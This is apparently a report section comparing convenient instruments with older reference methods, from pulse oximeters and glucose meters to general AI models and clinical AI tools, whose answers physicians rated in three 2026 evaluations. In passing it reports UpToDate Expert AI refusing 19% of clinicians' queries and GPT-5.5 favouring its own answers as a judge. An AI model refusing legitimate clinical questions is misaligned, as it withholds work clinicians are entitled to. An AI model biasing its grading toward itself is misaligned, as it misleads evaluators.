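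These percentages do not apply to everyone who wears an oximeter, because doctors order arterial samples mainly for sicker patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* also objects that the researchers pooled devices from several manufacturers, which could hide good products among bad ones. The general finding has held up, however. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on ordinary wards in American veterans' hospitals. The extent of the harm is less clear. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that missed low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients but that the evidence on its clinical effects was too thin for firm conclusions.

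The FDA tried to address skin colour in its 2013 guidance on laboratory testing, but the guidance was voluntary, and research described in Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters for Skin Tone Bias* suggests that few manufacturers followed it. After advisory meetings and a discussion paper, the agency proposed stronger recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), including tests on more people with a wider range of skin tones. The FDA expects some existing oximeters to pass without major changes and has offered to review their new labels within 30 days. The new recommendations would also be non-binding, and they were still a draft in April 2026.

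### Bedside glucose meters

Blood glucose can change quickly, and a hospital laboratory's result may come too late to guide the next dose of insulin. A bedside meter gives a reading within seconds from a drop of blood on a test strip. Many strips once used the enzyme GDH-PQQ, which reacts with maltose, galactose and xylose as well as glucose. Most people have almost none of these other sugars in their blood, so the strips worked well for them.

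Some treatments add other sugars to the blood. Certain immunoglobulin products contain maltose, and the body produces maltose from icodextrin, an ingredient in some fluids for peritoneal dialysis, which treats kidney failure by using the lining of the abdomen as a filter. In patients on these treatments, the meter counted maltose as glucose. It could show a normal or high level while the patient's true glucose was dangerously low, and a nurse who trusted the reading might give insulin and lower the level further.

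From 1997 to 2009, the FDA received 13 reports of deaths in which someone had documented this interference, according to Health Imaging's *FDA warns of glucose monitoring technology*. All 13 people died in healthcare facilities. The true number may be higher, because a report required someone to suspect the meter, find evidence and tell the FDA. Nobody knows how many patients were exposed, so we can't calculate a death rate from these reports.

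This case is a real example of the problem with the hypothetical pharmacy tool, whose errors all concerned patients with kidney failure. A hospital could have compared the meter's readings with laboratory results hundreds of times and found good agreement if none of the patients was on a dialysis fluid that interfered with the meter.

Warnings did not reach everyone who needed them. BioWorld reports that the FDA issued a safety alert about the problem in 2006, yet six of the 13 deaths occurred from 2008 onwards. Kidney specialists knew about the interference, but *Renal Association Clinical Practice Guideline on peritoneal dialysis in adults and children* says the errors typically occurred in emergency rooms and on other wards, where staff were unfamiliar with peritoneal dialysis. According to CLP's *FDA Issues Public Health Notification on Glucose Monitoring Technology*, the FDA issued a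 further notice in August 2009, listing the affected brands and telling healthcare facilities to use alternatives.

Many manufacturers then redesigned the enzyme so that maltose no longer affected it, according to *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. Other substances could still distort bedside meter readings. *Pseudohyperglycemia Secondary to High-Dose Intravenous Vitamin C Managed as Diabetic Ketoacidosis* describes a 71-year-old woman with no history of diabetes who had received large doses of vitamin C. A bedside meter measured her blood sugar at 453 mg/dL, while a test on blood from a vein at about the same time gave 128, which is not dangerous. Her doctors treated her for a diabetic emergency. She later died, and the case report concludes that low blood sugar probably contributed.

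Newer devices also have weaknesses. *Dynamic Interference Testing* exposed two continuous glucose sensors, which patients wear on the skin, to 68 substances. Galactose and xylose each more than doubled the reading of the Abbott Libre 2. Xylose had no substantial effect on the Dexcom G6, but the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) more than doubled its reading. A laboratory test cannot show how often patients reach such concentrations, but these results show that one sensor's weaknesses are a poor guide to another's.

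### Tablets in the cockpit

Pilots used to carry paper charts, checklists and manuals in a flight bag. An electronic flight bag is a device that displays the same information and can do some calculations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first issued guidance on such devices in July 2002, eight years before Apple sold the first iPad, so guidance was already in place when pilots quickly adopted tablets. By the time the FAA updated it in 2012, the iPad had "gained a huge following among pilots in all segments of aviation", according to AIN's *FAA Updates Electronic Flight Bag Guidance* (2012).

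The FAA limits tablets according to what would happen if they failed. *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024), the current guidance for airlines and other commercial operators, allows only applications whose failure would have no effect on safety or be a minor hazard. In aviation, "minor" roughly means a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in crew workload. A minor-hazard application may replace paper that the crew must carry, but only within an FAA-authorised programme. No tablet application may replace an instrument that the aircraft must have. Anyone who wants to add a new kind of application must submit a hazard assessment and persuade the FAA that a failure would be minor at worst.

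How serious a failure is depends largely on what else the crew has. A pilot who loses the only chart during an approach in cloud is in serious trouble, but one who can look at a colleague's tablet is only briefly distracted. The 2012 guidance therefore called for at least two portable devices before an operator removed its paper, according to PRISM Solutions' *Electronic Flight Bag (EFB) Standards* (2023). Two identical tablets with the same software could still fail together after a bad update, so the second one is better protection against a dead battery.

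Tablets also bring hazards that paper did not. The FAA asks operators to show that the device does not interfere with the aircraft's radios, survives a sudden loss of cabin pressure, and has a lithium battery that meets fire-safety standards. Operators also have to consider what would happen if a pilot entered the wrong data and nobody noticed.

Whether the guidance applies to a tablet depends on how the pilot is using it. A tablet that shows an authorised chart is an electronic flight bag. When the pilot opens personal email on it, it becomes an ordinary personal device, which the rules largely prohibit pilots from using on duty.

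The FAA was especially cautious about showing the aircraft's own position on a tablet's map, because a pilot might start to navigate by it. According to Flying's *FAA Updates Commercial EFB Guidelines*, the agency did not allow this until 2017, and then only if an installed display also showed the position. The pilot could then use the tablet for convenience and check it against a certified display.

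In its guidance, the FAA decided in advance which jobs a consumer device could do. The guidance contains no accident statistics, so it cannot show how well those limits have worked.

### A spreadsheet in England's contact tracing

In autumn 2020, England had one database for COVID-19 laboratory results and another for contact tracers. The tracers phoned people with the disease, asked whom they had met and advised those contacts to isolate. Public Health England, the agency in charge, processed the results in an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. When the data passed that limit, the extra cases did not reach the tracers.

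*Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) reports that 15,841 cases went missing in this way between 25 September and 2 October, or 15–20% of all new cases. Patients still received their own results, but about 48,000 of their recent contacts were not promptly told to isolate. The agency discovered the problem overnight on 2–3 October and passed on the missing cases.

Some districts lost many more cases than others, apparently by chance, so Fetzer and Graeber estimated the damage by comparing the later course of the epidemic across 315 districts. They concluded that the error was associated with between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths. The lower infection estimate is equivalent to eight extra infections for each delayed case. That is conceivable in a growing epidemic, where one early infection leads to many more, but Fetzer and Graeber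 advised against taking the size of the effect at face value.

A later study of individuals found much less harm. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in…*, compared 15,285 people whose cases reached the tracers late with 43,742 whose cases did not. The median time from test to tracing was six days in the first group and three in the second. The delay should have mattered most for contacts of contacts. Among those who lived in a different household from the person who exposed them, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly, and Findlater and colleagues concluded that the effect on public health was limited.

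Both studies have important limitations. Fetzer and Graeber's comparison includes infections that tracers never recorded, but any unmeasured reason for faster spread in the affected districts would inflate the result. Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?* made this point in an otherwise favourable appraisal. Findlater and colleagues could count only people whom patients had named, and tracers reached just over half of the first set of contacts. Their result for deaths among contacts of contacts was compatible with anything from a 90% reduction in the odds to a fourfold increase.

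*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues, 2025) rated the Findlater study as high quality and its results as "not suggestive" of a benefit from tracing. The UK Health Security Agency, which took over this work from Public Health England, commissioned the review. The two studies leave a wide range of possible harm, so 1,500 deaths is not an established toll.

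### How the cases compare

In all five cases, some part of the older method survived and could have served as a check.

| New instrument | What survived of the older method | Why users could miss errors | Effect of the switch on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure monitor | Trained observers, as the reference for validation | Readings look plausible and harm takes years | Probably a gain with a validated monitor, otherwise uncertain |
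| Pulse oximeter | Arterial samples for some patients | Errors are more common in one group | Probably a gain, but an unequal one |
| Glucose meter | Laboratory tests | Errors affect patients on particular treatments | A gain for most users and a danger to those patients |
| Tablet | Installed flight instruments | A wrong entry can produce a plausible result | Probably little added risk |
| Spreadsheet | The laboratory database | A shortened file looks complete | A loss, of disputed size |

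These judgements about safety depend on what people would otherwise have used. Few patients can have a trained observer at home every morning, and no hospital could take an arterial sample every minute, so for these uses an imperfect instrument filled long gaps between measurements. Expert bodies now generally recommend validated automatic monitors even where a trained observer is available, because automation removes most of the observer's mistakes. The spreadsheet is different because a properly built link between the two databases would have served patients at least as well, although the spreadsheet may have been quicker to set up.

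A surviving reference method is useful only if someone compares its results with those of the newer instrument. Hospitals had the arterial samples that revealed the oximeter's errors, but nobody used them this way until researchers paired them with oximeter readings and separated the patients by race. The woman who had received vitamin C had a correct and an incorrect glucose result on the same day, and her doctors acted on the incorrect one. Comparison also takes skill. As hospitals discard their mercury columns, somebody still has to train the observers whose readings manufacturers use to test new monitors.

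The errors were hard to see mainly because a wrong answer looked like a right one. An oximeter could show 94% when the true figure was different, without any warning, whereas IDx-DR rejects photographs it cannot read. The errors also mostly affected people whom the ordinary user rarely saw or did not think of as a separate group. An emergency nurse might use a glucose meter safely for years before meeting a patient on icodextrin.

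The complete failure was discovered much sooner than the partial ones. Public Health England found its missing cases about a week after the first of them should have arrived. The glucose strip problem persisted for more than a decade after the earliest death in the FDA's count, and the oximeter problem lasted even longer. Readings that are wrong for one patient in nine may look like ordinary variation, so they are harder to detect than missing records, which can be found by counting.

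Aviation was the only case in which the main safeguards came before widespread use. The FAA had an advantage because it already supervised a limited number of airlines and could withhold permission. Blood pressure monitors, by contrast, go to millions of separate buyers, most of whom have never heard of validation. The FAA also avoided the hardest question by keeping tablets out of functions whose failure would be serious. A hospital could likewise use a general model to draft letters but not to set doses, though it would have to enforce that limit itself.

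The medical pattern may be repeating with watches and other wearables that estimate blood pressure without a cuff. They are more comfortable than cuffs and may be cheaper, but an expert analysis found them not yet ready for clinical use, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Cuffless blood pressure measurement devices*. Several of the lists Picone and colleagues describe do not cover them.

### How far the comparison with general models goes

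These cases are better evidence of how convenient replacements fail, and why the failures last, than of how often they fail. Four are well known because something went wrong, and the fifth because a regulator wrote detailed rules. A replacement that caused no trouble would have attracted fewer studies.

Four of the five instruments also had narrow functions, at least in the uses that regulators assessed. A blood pressure monitor has one function, so a laboratory can test it on a suitable range of people and say whether it passed. Nobody can list in advance all the questions that doctors and engineers will put to a general model. The spreadsheet most resembles a general model, because Excel's makers did not design it for contact tracing and could not have validated it for that use. But its row limit was fixed and documented, and the same oversized file would have failed at the same row every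 time, whereas a general model's answers can vary from run to run.

The difference is larger when versions change. Several lists of approved blood pressure monitors let a manufacturer carry a validation over to a new monitor without another trial, but the manufacturer must typically provide a notarised statement that the cuff, inflation system, software and formula are unchanged. The maker of a general AI model could not sign such a statement for a new version, because the new version is meant to behave differently.

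The maker of an online model can update it to correct an error for every user on the same day, while a faulty glucose strip may stay in a hospital cupboard long after a warning about it. But an update could also introduce a new error for every user, including those who had carefully tested the previous version.

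## Head-to-head tests of general models and clinical reference tools

Unlike blood pressure monitors, AI tools that answer doctors' questions have no agreed standard to be tested against, so researchers who compare them with general models have to design their own tests. General models did better in one of three evaluations in 2026, and clinical tools did better in the other two.

The clinical tools in these tests, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, are also built on language models and, unlike IDx-DR, are not validated. Each test therefore compared two unvalidated options, and none set a pass mark. A win shows that one option's answers were better on that test, but not that they were safe enough for patients.

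### Early contests on exam questions

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues then reported a score of 90.2% for GPT-4 without any extra medical training. They changed only how they prompted the model. For each question, they added similar questions with worked answers as examples, asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, and took the most common answer from several runs, with the answer options shuffled for each run.

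The result resembled GPT-4's win over BloombergGPT in finance. But an exam question includes the facts needed to answer it and has one correct option, while a doctor's question about a patient may leave out important facts and have several acceptable answers.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

Vishwanath and colleagues, who work with NYU Langone Health in New York, posted their first comparison in December 2025. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer models and a new title, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on three sets of questions:

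- 500 questions from MedQA.
- 500 items from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations from OpenAI. Each item has a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, that physicians helped to write.
- 100 queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during their work.

The general models scored higher on all three. The 100 real queries are the best evidence, because they had never been public and so could not have been in any model's training data. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three raters for each answer. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. The journal also published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File* (2026), which gives these results:

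| System | Mean score | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

Google AI Overview is the free summary that appears above ordinary search results. The researchers added it for comparison, and it did about as well as the two clinical products.

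All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, although when their scores differed, it was usually by a single point. The overall ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one answer.

UpToDate's refusals made it less useful, but the refusal rate alone does not show whether UpToDate would have answered those questions incorrectly.

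The clinicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations (invented facts). Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between the systems on either, but 100 questions are too few to reveal rare harm, so this result does not show that the systems are equally safe.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity (2.84), and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge." The clinicians' comments only partly support this. The researchers sorted 101 comments that clinicians had left on low-scoring answers. In 13, clinicians called OpenEvidence's answers disorganized, but in 12 they said its answers omitted something that mattered for safety, compared with 10 for the three general models combined. Comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so these counts are only suggestive.

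### Questions from OpenEvidence's users

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked a different group of researchers to run another comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Jean Feng and colleagues published *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in a single week in June.

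The judges were 149 practising US physicians. Each saw questions from their own specialty with two unlabelled answers, and said which was better, or that they were about equal, on five measures. For each system, Feng and colleagues calculated a win difference:

win difference = % of comparisons won − % of comparisons lost

A system that wins as often as it loses scores zero. OpenEvidence was ahead on every measure:

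| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

When physicians compared the accuracy of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. These preferences don't show how much more often OpenEvidence was right, because a physician could prefer one of two correct answers, or the less dangerous of two wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

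Answer length also influenced the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and lost heavily in those, but when its answer was longer, it won on accuracy about as often as it lost. OpenEvidence still won when its answers were shorter, so length does not explain its lead.

The ratings for source quality are harder to interpret. In the main analysis, physicians saw each answer without its citations, so they had to judge the sources from whatever the text mentioned. Half of all ratings took about two minutes or less, which left little time to read two answers or look anything up.

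OpenEvidence recruited the judges by emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. Physicians who like the product may have been more willing to take part, and OpenEvidence users favoured it more strongly than non-users. But physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it on accuracy, by 22.6 points.

### NOHARM

Neither study measured in detail what might happen to a patient whose doctor followed the advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) designed a test to measure this in *First, do NOHARM*, and published a much larger version in July 2026. They built 100 cases in ten specialties from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They then wrote ten variants of each case, with changes such as an extra item in the medical history that should not affect the advice, which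 made 1,100 tasks including the originals.

For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A system makes an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

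In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission by suggesting that treatment go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent general and medical language models, along with four clinical products that use retrieval-augmented generation. Palmer identifies these as the products of OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, and gives the rates for each group:

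| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Four clinical products | 2.9–5.4% |
| Language models used alone | 8.9–24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

The differences among the four clinical products were not statistically significant. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. These are hard for a doctor to catch because an incomplete answer can look complete.

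Doing nothing can only cause omissions, so the 37% figure means that about 37 of every 100 cases contained something critical that could be missed. If four-fifths of severe errors are omissions, a model with severe errors in 24.6% of cases misses something critical in about 20 of every 100, or roughly half of the cases where that was possible. A product with a rate of 2.9% misses something critical in about one in 16 of those cases.

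Wu and colleagues also point out that every system did better than inaction, which matters where patients wait a long time for a specialist. But the usual alternative is a doctor's own judgement, which is rarely as harmful as doing nothing.

To compare overall quality, they combined precision (*P*), the share of a system's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall (*R*), the share of appropriate actions that it includes:

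F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

They gave mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one action that would be severe to omit, two that would be moderate and four that would be mild, for a total weight of 44. An answer that omits only the four mild actions has a recall of 40/44, or 91%. An answer that omits only the severe one has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, even though it includes six of the seven actions and the first answer includes only three. If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, their F1 scores are 0.95 and 0.63.

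Prompts that asked for a complete plan improved the general models' answers but worsened those of the clinical products, probably because the products' makers had already built in suitable instructions. The clinical products still led as a group with every prompt. Their answers also varied less when Wu and colleagues changed irrelevant details, though every system lost some quality. General models improved further when a strong model from a different company reviewed their answers, which suggests that part of the clinical products' lead comes from engineering that others could copy.

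The rates don't estimate how often these systems harm patients, because the cases are difficult outpatient problems and a real doctor would reject some bad advice. Google models scored the answers against the physicians' ratings. They agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but they were strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. This lowered every system's scores but should affect the ranking less.

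### Doctors working with a general model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 physicians in general fields such as internal and family medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the cases, two under each of three conditions:

- Conventional resources, including internet search and reference works but no AI.
- A chat window with GPT-5.4.
- Any resource they liked, including clinical AI products.

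This is the closest any of the three evaluations came to testing a general model against a curated reference database. Physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4, or with a free choice of resources, than with conventional resources alone. The result is about written plans, not patients, but randomization makes it good evidence that AI access caused the improvement.

Physicians with AI help still scored below the leading general models working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

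This doesn't mean doctors should accept everything an AI tool suggests. The scoring rewards long, comprehensive plans, and the raters ignored cost. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the paediatrician Joel Selanikio says that following every OpenEvidence recommendation for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

Doctors may also pick the wrong suggestions. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics that used an AI support tool. The tool's advice nearly always matched local guidelines, but when clinicians acted on its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial. A doctor's review is therefore an uncertain safeguard for either kind of tool.

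### Why the results differ

The three evaluations differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 public test items and 100 queries to NYU's GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence and 187 HealthBench items | 100 consultation cases with ten variants each |
| Judges | An answer key, three general models and 12 clinicians | 149 physicians matched by specialty | Google models applying physicians' ratings |
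| What they scored | The quality of each answer | Which of two answers was better | Harmful advice and omissions |
| Access to clinical tools | Browser | Direct software connection | Direct software connection |
| Clinical companies' role | None in running the tests | OpenEvidence supplied questions, ran the survey and paid the judges | Companies provided access |
| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical products |

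In both studies that used doctors' everyday queries, the kind of tool the doctors had originally asked performed best. Eric Oermann, the senior author of the *Nature Medicine* paper, told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. Doctors may have learned what each tool does well and chosen their questions accordingly. Adam Rodman, a co-senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak about using OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. NOHARM avoids this selection problem because its cases come from questions that doctors sent to human specialists.

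The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because two of the studies used HealthBench and still got different results. General models scored higher on it in the *Nature Medicine* study, but the physicians in Feng's study preferred OpenEvidence's answers on HealthBench questions, by 14.1 points on accuracy. The two groups sampled different items and scored the answers differently. Vishwanath and colleagues had AI models apply fixed rubrics, while Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare two answers.

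The reviewers' main concern about the *Nature Medicine* paper was its use of AI judges. In the first draft, one OpenAI model graded another's answers on OpenAI's own test, which one reviewer called "unavoidable epistemic circularity". The researchers replaced the single judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. The reviewer said this reduced the circularity but did not remove it, and the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their primary evidence.

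Feng and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour their own answers by having three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings tended to run opposite to the physicians'. A panel of all three models did little better. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so general models don't always win even when AI judges favour their own answers. This bias may explain some of the general models' lead on HealthBench, but it cannot explain why 12 human clinicians preferred them on NYU's queries.

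The systems also differed in age. For MedQA and HealthBench, Vishwanath and colleagues compared answers they had collected from the clinical tools between September and November 2025 with answers from general models in February 2026. They collected new answers from every system for the 100 real queries, so those results are fairer. OpenEvidence may have improved by June, when Feng's study took place, but outsiders can't easily check because the company gives no version number.

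Researchers can question an AI system through its website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the questions. The *Nature Medicine* researchers used APIs for the general models but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because they had no API access to those tools. Wu and colleagues tried both methods on some clinical products and got worse results from the websites every time, although they ran the two sets of tests on slightly different dates. The *Nature Medicine* study may therefore have understated what the clinical tools can do. But doctors use the websites, so the API results in the other two studies may be better than what doctors see.

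OpenEvidence had more influence over Feng's study than a company ideally should, since it supplied the questions and recruited and paid the physicians. The researchers were not affiliated with the company, however. They fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released all the questions, answers and ratings. Wu and colleagues report mainly public and charitable funding. Some of them have consulted for Google, but Google's models did not win.

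NOHARM deserves the most weight on safety because it tested the most systems, measured potential harm directly, and did not take its questions from either kind of tool. Its results suggest that in mid-2026 the leading clinical products were less likely than general models to leave something critical out of a treatment plan. The NYU ratings favour general models for short everyday questions, but they come from one hospital and only 100 queries. Neither result shows professional-grade reliability, because nobody has established an acceptable rate of severe error for this kind of advice.

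### The dispute over the *Nature Medicine* paper

The paper threatened the business of OpenEvidence, which is valued at $12 billion and estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. According to Spichak, the company wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology.

Its scientific objections largely matched those of the reviewers. It argued that general models had probably seen the public questions and answers during training. It also said that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style, and gave an example in which OpenEvidence scored 20% worse for not using a particular email header. Its last objection was that the researchers added the 100 real queries only after reviewers criticized the public tests, which Kucharski confirmed from the published reviews. But adding a better test in response to criticism is a normal part of peer review, and the new test gave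 the same ranking.

The objection about training data is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench but does not apply to the NYU queries. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not explained how they chose those queries, and UpToDate called the sample "non-reproducible". The researchers published their rubric and some examples but not the full set. Keeping test questions private prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the selection was fair. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. They compared scores on the two groups and found no sign that any system had memorized the public cases.

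OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for API access to build a competing product at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the hospital and journal required. Kucharski noted that some of the company's claims concern private events that outsiders cannot check. A motive for bias would not by itself explain the ratings of 12 clinicians who did not know which system they were judging.

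The companies still decide which outsiders can test their products properly. Four of them gave Wu and colleagues API access, but UpToDate Expert AI does not appear in the results. A spokesperson for its owner told Palmer that the company carefully evaluates such requests. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, said his company would grant access case by case, only if it could advise researchers on how to run the test, and would refuse multiple-choice tests. If companies agree only to tests they expect to do well in, the published evidence will overstate how well their products perform. Makers of general models have less control, since anyone can pay to use their APIs.

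### What later tests add

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, as Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026), less than two months after Nadler had ruled out multiple-choice tests as a condition of access. The score adds little to the comparison. If public exam questions are poor evidence for general models because the answers may be in their training data, the same is true of Darwin.

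Feng and colleagues tested newer versions of GPT and Claude than Vishwanath and colleagues did, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. The next generation of general models could narrow or reverse the clinical products' lead in NOHARM. Wu and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard and keep most of their cases private, so they can repeat the test without starting again. Repeating Feng's comparison would require recruiting specialists each time.

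Other researchers have checked OpenEvidence for specific errors instead of ranking it. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts. They confirmed no invented references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. This is reassuring because language models are known to invent references, but the researchers did not check whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims.

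A clinical AI tool can cite a real source and still give a wrong answer. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes medication errors by OpenEvidence, including misread research and a dangerously high dose. A doctor who sees a real citation beside such a dose may be less likely to question it, and would have to open the source to find the mistake.

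## Tests on medical images, risk prediction and patient triage

Many medical algorithms do narrower work than products such as OpenEvidence. They estimate a patient's risk, mark a fracture or sort patients by urgency, so researchers can check the output against what later happened to the patient or what a panel of doctors agreed on. Specialist tools are clearly better than general models at predicting hospital outcomes, but the evidence on images and triage is more mixed.

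### Predicting what happens to hospital patients

A hospital that knows which patients are likely to return soon after discharge can keep them longer or arrange help at home. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify these patients from doctors' notes. They compared general models with Lang1, a family of small models they built at NYU Langone Health. They trained Lang1 on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the hospital system's records, mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text.

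Eric Oermann is the senior author of both this study, in which the specialized model won, and the *Nature Medicine* paper in which general models beat clinical tools at answering questions. A fixed preference for one kind of model cannot explain both results, although his group did have an interest in Lang1's success.

The test uses 668,331 notes and covers five tasks:

- whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge
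- whether the patient will die in hospital
- how long the patient will stay
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness is
- whether the insurer will refuse to pay.

Jiang and colleagues scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The test notes came from 2024, after the period covered by Lang1's training. Some models were also fine-tuned, which means they were trained further on examples of the task, here notes paired with the real outcomes.

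| Model | Parameters | Tuned on hospital outcomes | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | Yes | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | No | 59.5% |

Lang1-1B led on every task. It beat Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size and had the same kind of tuning, by almost 13 points, probably because of the hospital notes. But the notes alone did not teach Lang1 to predict outcomes. Before tuning, its predictions were no better than chance however much text it had processed, even as its reading comprehension improved. It had to learn from records of which patients had come back or had their claims refused, and the untuned general models had no such records.

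The 70-billion-parameter model came within five points of Lang1. Because of memory limits, the researchers tuned it by training only a small set of added parameters, so full tuning might have narrowed the gap. This report counts a general model that a hospital has tuned on its own outcomes as a specialist tool.

Untuned DeepSeek R1 did well only at predicting death in hospital, scoring 94.2% against 95.9% for Lang1. It scored 60–71% on the other four tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models have already learned the signs of approaching death because medical publications describe them well. In the first version of the study, from November 2025, some untuned models scored as low as 36.6% on the other tasks, which is worse than guessing.

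AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, but a hospital often needs the probability itself. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. Suppose a hospital phones every discharged patient whose predicted risk of returning is above 20%. If a model halves every risk, its AUROC stays the same because the order of the patients does not change. But a patient with a true risk of 30% appears to have a risk of 15% and gets no call.

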